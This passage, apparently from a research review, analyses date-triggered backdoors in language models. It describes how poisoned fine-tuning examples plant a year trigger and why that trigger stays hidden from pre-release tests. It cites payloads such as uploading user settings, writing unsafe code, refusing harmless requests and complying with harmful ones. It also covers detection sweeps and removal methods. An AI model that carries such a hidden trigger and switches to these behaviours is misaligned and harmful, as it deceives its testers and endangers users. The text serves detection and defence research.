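Small samples can easily produce a dispute like this. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 150, and a December date shortens them by 5%, or 20 words. With 80 answers for each month, random variation in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 24 words, which is larger than the effect. One careful tester could find a clear drop and another could find none. A reliable test would need about 900 answers for each month.

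If the effect were real, a date sweep would find a change that returns every December in a model that nobody had tampered with. Repeating the test would only confirm it. To decide whether someone had planted it, the tester would have to look at other evidence:

- The nature of the change. Shorter answers have many possible causes, whereas an upload to an unknown address has few innocent ones.
- The behaviour of related models. If the original model shows the same change, the fine-tuning did not introduce it.
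- The sharpness of the change. A payload that is absent on 31 December and present on almost every request dated 1 January suggests a learned rule, while a gradual drift suggests ordinary associations with the season.

None of these settles a case like Kumar's, in which the original model already wrote unsafe code about half the time.

### Searches of public models

There seems to be no published search of public models for date triggers. In the closest work, Haselhorst and colleagues checked two released models from Chinese companies for censorship. Qwen2.5 differed more from the clean comparison model on prompts about political topics sensitive in China than on any of the other 517 groups of prompts. The signal for DeepSeek's model was much weaker. They do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because the comparison shows only that the two versions of a model differ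 on those topics.

This check relied on prompts that happened to include the right topic, and a search for date triggers would likewise have to include the right year. The ten-year sweep suggested above would take 1,000 responses per model, fewer than the 3,000 that Pallakonda and colleagues collect for their high-temperature test. A site that hosts models could run this sweep on its most popular downloads. It would find payloads that a monitor can recognise and that the year alone triggers. Until someone runs such a search, the lack of known cases among public models is weak evidence that there are none.

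## Whether a date in the context makes a different kind of backdoor

A model learns a date trigger and a password trigger from the same sort of poisoned examples. A backdoor that waits for a date still seems to need its own kind of test, because a tester can try every date in a ten-year period but not every possible password. Researchers have treated the date as one more trigger, as a trigger that differs in practice, and as a trigger that involves no real delay because the model stores no history.

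### Three answers

The argument for treating a date as an ordinary trigger is that it reaches the model as text, like everything else in the context, and training can link any recognisable text to a payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the prompt begins with the rare phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. An attacker could replace "Quartz ledger:" with "Current year: 2028" and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

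Pallakonda and colleagues take this view of *SilentCall*. They chose the date because it was simple, and they write that nothing in their training procedure depends on it. Researchers already count much stranger conditions as triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which is about backdoors that a particular speaker activates, cites one study in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model and another in which it is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation.

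The argument that date triggers differ in practice from other triggers concerns what happens after release. Kumar contrasts rare character sequences with a statement such as "the year is 2024", which has a normal meaning, so a filter that looks for odd input will not remove it. Standard test sets may also lack the trigger. The victim's own software supplies the date, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything, whereas someone relying on "Quartz ledger:" would have to get the phrase into each victim's prompt. A new year also reaches every time zone within 26 hours, so the payload can start for all users at almost the same time.

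Ding and colleagues give the third answer. They argue that earlier backdoor research shares an "immediacy assumption" that the harmful behaviour appears as soon as the trigger does. They compare their counter with four earlier attacks, all of which they classify as instant and without stored state. None of the four uses a date, but the argument applies to dates too. A *SilentCall* model given a 2026 date uploads the user's settings at once, whatever the real date is. In the notation used earlier, its response is f(x, d), which depends only on the request x and the stated date d. A counter adds a stored history h, so the response becomes f(x, d, h), and the same text can get different answers on different days.

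Some earlier backdoors stay dormant until someone retrains the model. Ding and colleagues don't count these as genuinely delayed, because retraining activates them, rather than something that happens while the model is in use.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) also separates the type of trigger from build-up over time, sorting earlier attacks along five dimensions that include explicit triggers, harmless-looking semantic triggers, and temporal or stateful build-up. It defines an explicit trigger as a rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts. "Quartz ledger:" fits that definition, but a date that a chat template adds to every conversation does not and is closer to a semantic trigger.

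### Delay without memory

Some of the best-known time bombs delay their payload without storing any history. Michelangelo, for example, kept no count of days and instead checked the date on the computer's clock. A date-conditioned model also relies on the computer's clock, which supplies the date through the chat template. A user who types the same request in 2027 and 2028 may get a normal answer the first time and the payload the second, because the software has updated the date in the context.

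Ding and colleagues describe a delayed attack as one that needs both a trigger and a separate delay condition. A model without memory can even meet this description. Suppose a model produces its payload only if the prompt contains a rare word and the context gives the year as 2028 or later. Users could enter the word throughout 2027 with no effect, and it would start to work on 1 January 2028.

Whether a backdoor uses memory affects how it can be tested. A tester can activate a date-conditioned backdoor early by editing the date in the context, but this doesn't affect a backdoor that relies on a counter. The distinction is useful for testing, but it doesn't show that date-conditioned backdoors lack a delay.

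Some triggers fall between the two. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as a trigger. Once the input passes a certain length, the model reveals its system message, even one made of random characters it never saw in training. The paper also tests "self-activating time bombs", which rely on chat software usually sending the model the whole conversation so far. The input grows with each exchange and can reach the threshold without anyone adding a trigger. The count is kept in the conversation, so it starts from zero in a new one.

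An older experiment weakens Ding and colleagues' claim that everyday words need a delay to work as triggers. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested nine trigger words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in 8,000 fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, "the" still worked as a trigger with an average of 1.72 inserted copies, although the model did not treat every normal sentence containing "the" as triggered. So a common word can serve as an immediate trigger in at least one design. However, the attacker still had to insert extra copies, whereas in the attack Ding and colleagues have in mind, the victim's ordinary use of the word is enough.

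A stated year comes closer to that attack and needs no counter. The trigger year is absent from the date line of every prompt until that year begins, when it appears in all of them. The trigger then becomes as common as "the", but it does not appear in tests run before that year.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares a time bomb in ordinary software with two backdoors in language models. The first and last columns apply to cases where the date is the only condition.

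| | Software time bomb | Rare-word trigger | Date-conditioned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the attacker plant it? | By adding a date comparison to the code | With poisoned examples that contain the word | With poisoned examples that state the trigger year and clean ones that state other years |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The computer's clock | Someone who knows the word | Usually the clock, through the chat template or other software |
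| Can a defender try every possible trigger? | Yes | Not if the word or phrase is hard to guess | Yes |
| Does it extend to dates the attacker never used? | Yes, exactly as the comparison specifies | A word has no later values | Unknown |
| How well does removal work? | Completely, once someone finds the code and deletes it | It depends on the method and the payload | It depends on the method and the payload |

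#### Planting

Model backdoors triggered by a date and by a rare word differ little here, which supports the view that a date is one more trigger. The only difference is in the clean examples. With a rare word, these can leave the word out, so the model learns to detect whether it is present. A date line appears in every example, so the model has to learn to tell which year it gives. An attacker could also need clean examples containing other values for a word trigger, if the trigger were one site code among many.

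#### Supplying the trigger

In a date-conditioned backdoor, as in a software time bomb, the victim's own software supplies the trigger. The same is true of some other triggers, such as a company's name or region. The company's own tests would normally include its name and region, but they won't include next year's date unless someone adds it.

The practical advantage of a date as a trigger is that it is certain to appear later but is absent from ordinary tests now. Other text can share this advantage, such as the version number of a program that doesn't exist yet, or news headlines from after the model's training, which Price and colleagues used as the trigger in their study.

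The advantage is also limited because users whose software states no date, or always the same one, may never trigger the backdoor. A defender who only suspects that the trigger is a date can still replace every date in the context, so Kumar's claim that input cleaning cannot remove such a trigger is too strong. Pallakonda and colleagues make the more careful claim that a defender cannot clean the input without knowing the trigger.

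#### Trying every trigger

A tester can search for both date-conditioned backdoors and software time bombs by trying every date, and a ten-year sweep covers only 3,653 dates. Rare-word triggers vary more in how hard they are to find than the comparison with a random password suggests. At one trial per second, a tester could try every word in a 50,000-word dictionary in about 14 hours. Trying every two-word phrase, such as "Quartz ledger", would take about 79 years, because there are 2.5 billion pairs.

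#### Dates outside the training examples

The nature of the trigger could matter most here. Phrase triggers can be narrow. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that, for a model with the trigger "tell me seriously", the attack success rate fell sharply when researchers inserted only "seriously", wherever in the text they put it. With image classifiers, part of a visual trigger often works.

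If a model treats 2026 as just another string, it may not respond to 2027, just as this model mostly did not respond to "seriously". But a model has also learned that 2027 comes after 2026, whereas rare phrases have no such order. The *Terminator* experiment showed that a year can trigger behavior through the model's associations with it, even when the fine-tuning examples never mentioned that year.

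The input-length backdoor shows that a model can learn to respond to a quantity once it passes a threshold. Length is easier in one respect, because the model receives each word's position as part of its normal calculation but has to read a year from digits. This makes a learned date threshold plausible, but it is not evidence that the *SilentCall* models have one.

### The nearest published comparison

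In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a rare word and a year as backdoor triggers in the same models with the same payloads. They inserted the rare word, "BadMagic", at a random place in each instruction, and the year trigger, "Current year: 2024", always at the start. They also tested a phrase without a number, "Discussing OpenAI", in the same position as the year. They fine-tuned every model in the experiment with the same settings.

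The table gives attack success rates averaged over four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Payload | "BadMagic" | "Discussing OpenAI" | "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging whether a text is positive or negative | 100% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Answering with a slanted tone | 79.3% | 51.8% | 10.2% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 92.4% | 93.9% | 62.9% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 88.9% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

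The year did much worse on two of the four payloads. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers such as "2024" are not distinctive enough in meaning for large models to associate them with the payload. This can only be part of the explanation, because the same year produced refusals 93.3% of the time on one model and 45.2% on another. The trigger's position doesn't explain the gap, since "Discussing OpenAI" appeared in the same position and did better on both payloads.

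The similar rates in the top and bottom rows are less informative than they look, because even without a trigger the backdoored models misjudged 48–63% of texts and complied with 9–62% of harmful requests. One model, Mistral-7B, complied with 84% before the researchers trained it. Untriggered refusals stayed at or below 2.5%, so the refusal test shows the trigger's effect much more clearly.

A further test used compliance as the payload and varied the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400. The year did better than "BadMagic" at every size, reaching 94.9% against 87.9% for the word. In the main comparison, the word had the same rate on the smaller Llama-2 model, but the year scored only 82.8%. If both tests used that model, the year's rate differed by 12 points between them, more than the gap between the two triggers in either test.

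#### Removal

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the refusal backdoors from the smaller Llama-2 model. The table shows the attack success rate after four of the methods.

| Method | "BadMagic" | "Discussing OpenAI" | "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 99.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 70.1% | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| Removing half the weights | 22.0% | 29.5% | 3.5% |
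| Storing the weights less precisely | 97.9% | 95.4% | 43.2% |
| CROW, which retrains the model to resist small internal disturbances | 11.7% | 2.6% | 0% |

The backdoor triggered by the year seems easiest to remove, but it was also by far the weakest before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor from 99.0% to 11.2%, so the method can also work on a trigger that isn't a date. The difference in the fine-tuning results is between the two fixed opening phrases and the word placed in random positions, rather than between the year and the other triggers.

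The same fine-tuning barely helped with harmful requests. The success rate went from 87.9% to 87.5% for "BadMagic", from 81.8% to 76.8% for "Discussing OpenAI" and from 82.8% to 85.2% for the year. These starting rates come from the main comparison. The removal results appear to show falls from 100%, 95.5% and 98.8%, but those starting figures are for misjudging texts. The payload affected removal by fine-tuning more than the choice between a word and a year did.

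*Patcher* (2026) also tests removal on a rare-word attack and a year attack. On a news-sorting task, one method cut the success rate of both to about 1%.

#### Why this is not a test of dates

The clean examples that Li and colleagues describe omit the trigger phrase rather than state a different year. A model could therefore fit the training data by responding to any prompt that begins "Current year:", and the experiment would give the same results. Nobody tested the models with 2023 or 2025. The overview of attacks in *BackdoorLLM* lists the year trigger under "Rare word", which fairly describes how the experiment used it.

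*FedGraph* (2026), a study of defences for models that several parties train together, does much the same. It calls the year attack "time-sensitive" but treats it as one of five standard attacks, inserting "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt. Such studies can compare a fixed phrase containing a year with other fixed phrases, but they cannot show whether a model treats the year as a date.

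### An experiment that would decide between the answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of date and word triggers that differ only in meaning. *SilentCall* has clean examples with other years in the same place as the trigger, but it has no word trigger. *BackdoorLLM* has word triggers but no such examples. A matched experiment would combine word triggers with clean examples of this kind.

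Every model would learn the same payload from the same conversations, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The system message would always contain one extra line, and only the content of that line would vary:

- A year. The trigger is 2028, and the clean copies state earlier years.
- A meaningless code. One made-up word is the trigger, and the clean copies contain other made-up words.
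- A city. This has a meaning but no natural order.
- A software version number. This has an order but is not a date.

Comparing a year with a meaningless code would test whether a date works like any other trigger. If it does, the two backdoors should need about the same number of poisoned examples and activate at similar rates when their triggers are absent. Testing a city name would show whether any difference arises because the year has an ordinary meaning, and testing a version number would show whether it arises because years have an order.

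The researchers would then test the models on years and version numbers absent from the training examples. If the payload appeared for both later years and higher version numbers, the cause would be order in general rather than anything special about dates. A second set of models, trained on several trigger years with gaps between them, would show whether one trigger year is too few to teach a threshold.

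In a fair removal test, the backdoors would have to start at equal strength, and those in *BackdoorLLM* did not. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words, then removed one at a time and measured how well the others still worked. The same procedure, used on a model with a date-triggered backdoor and a word-triggered one, would show whether removing one weakens the other. If removing either weakened the other about as much as it does with two word-triggered backdoors, the model would probably be storing them in similar ways.

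The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test prompts, because otherwise identical *SilentCall* runs had very different success rates. If one type of trigger installs in half of all runs and another in 90%, about 20 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pallakonda and colleagues needed about 25 minutes on four graphics processors to fine-tune their smaller model, so 80 runs would take less than a day and a half on the same equipment.

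The claim of a practical difference depends on how people use and check models, so the researchers cannot test it with training runs. They could instead give the finished models to testers who know nothing about the triggers and let them follow their usual release checks. The researchers would count how many backdoors the testers activated by chance, then set the clock to 2028 and run a sample of ordinary requests. If the claim is right, the year backdoor should stay hidden during the checks and then appear in nearly every request. The city backdoor should appear in both stages wherever the software states that city, and the code backdoor should appear in neither.

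Ding and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether a backdoor counts as "delayed" if it relies on a date supplied in its input, and no measurement can settle this. An experiment could confirm that a model with a counter gives different answers to identical text while a date-conditioned model doesn't, but both sides would expect that result.
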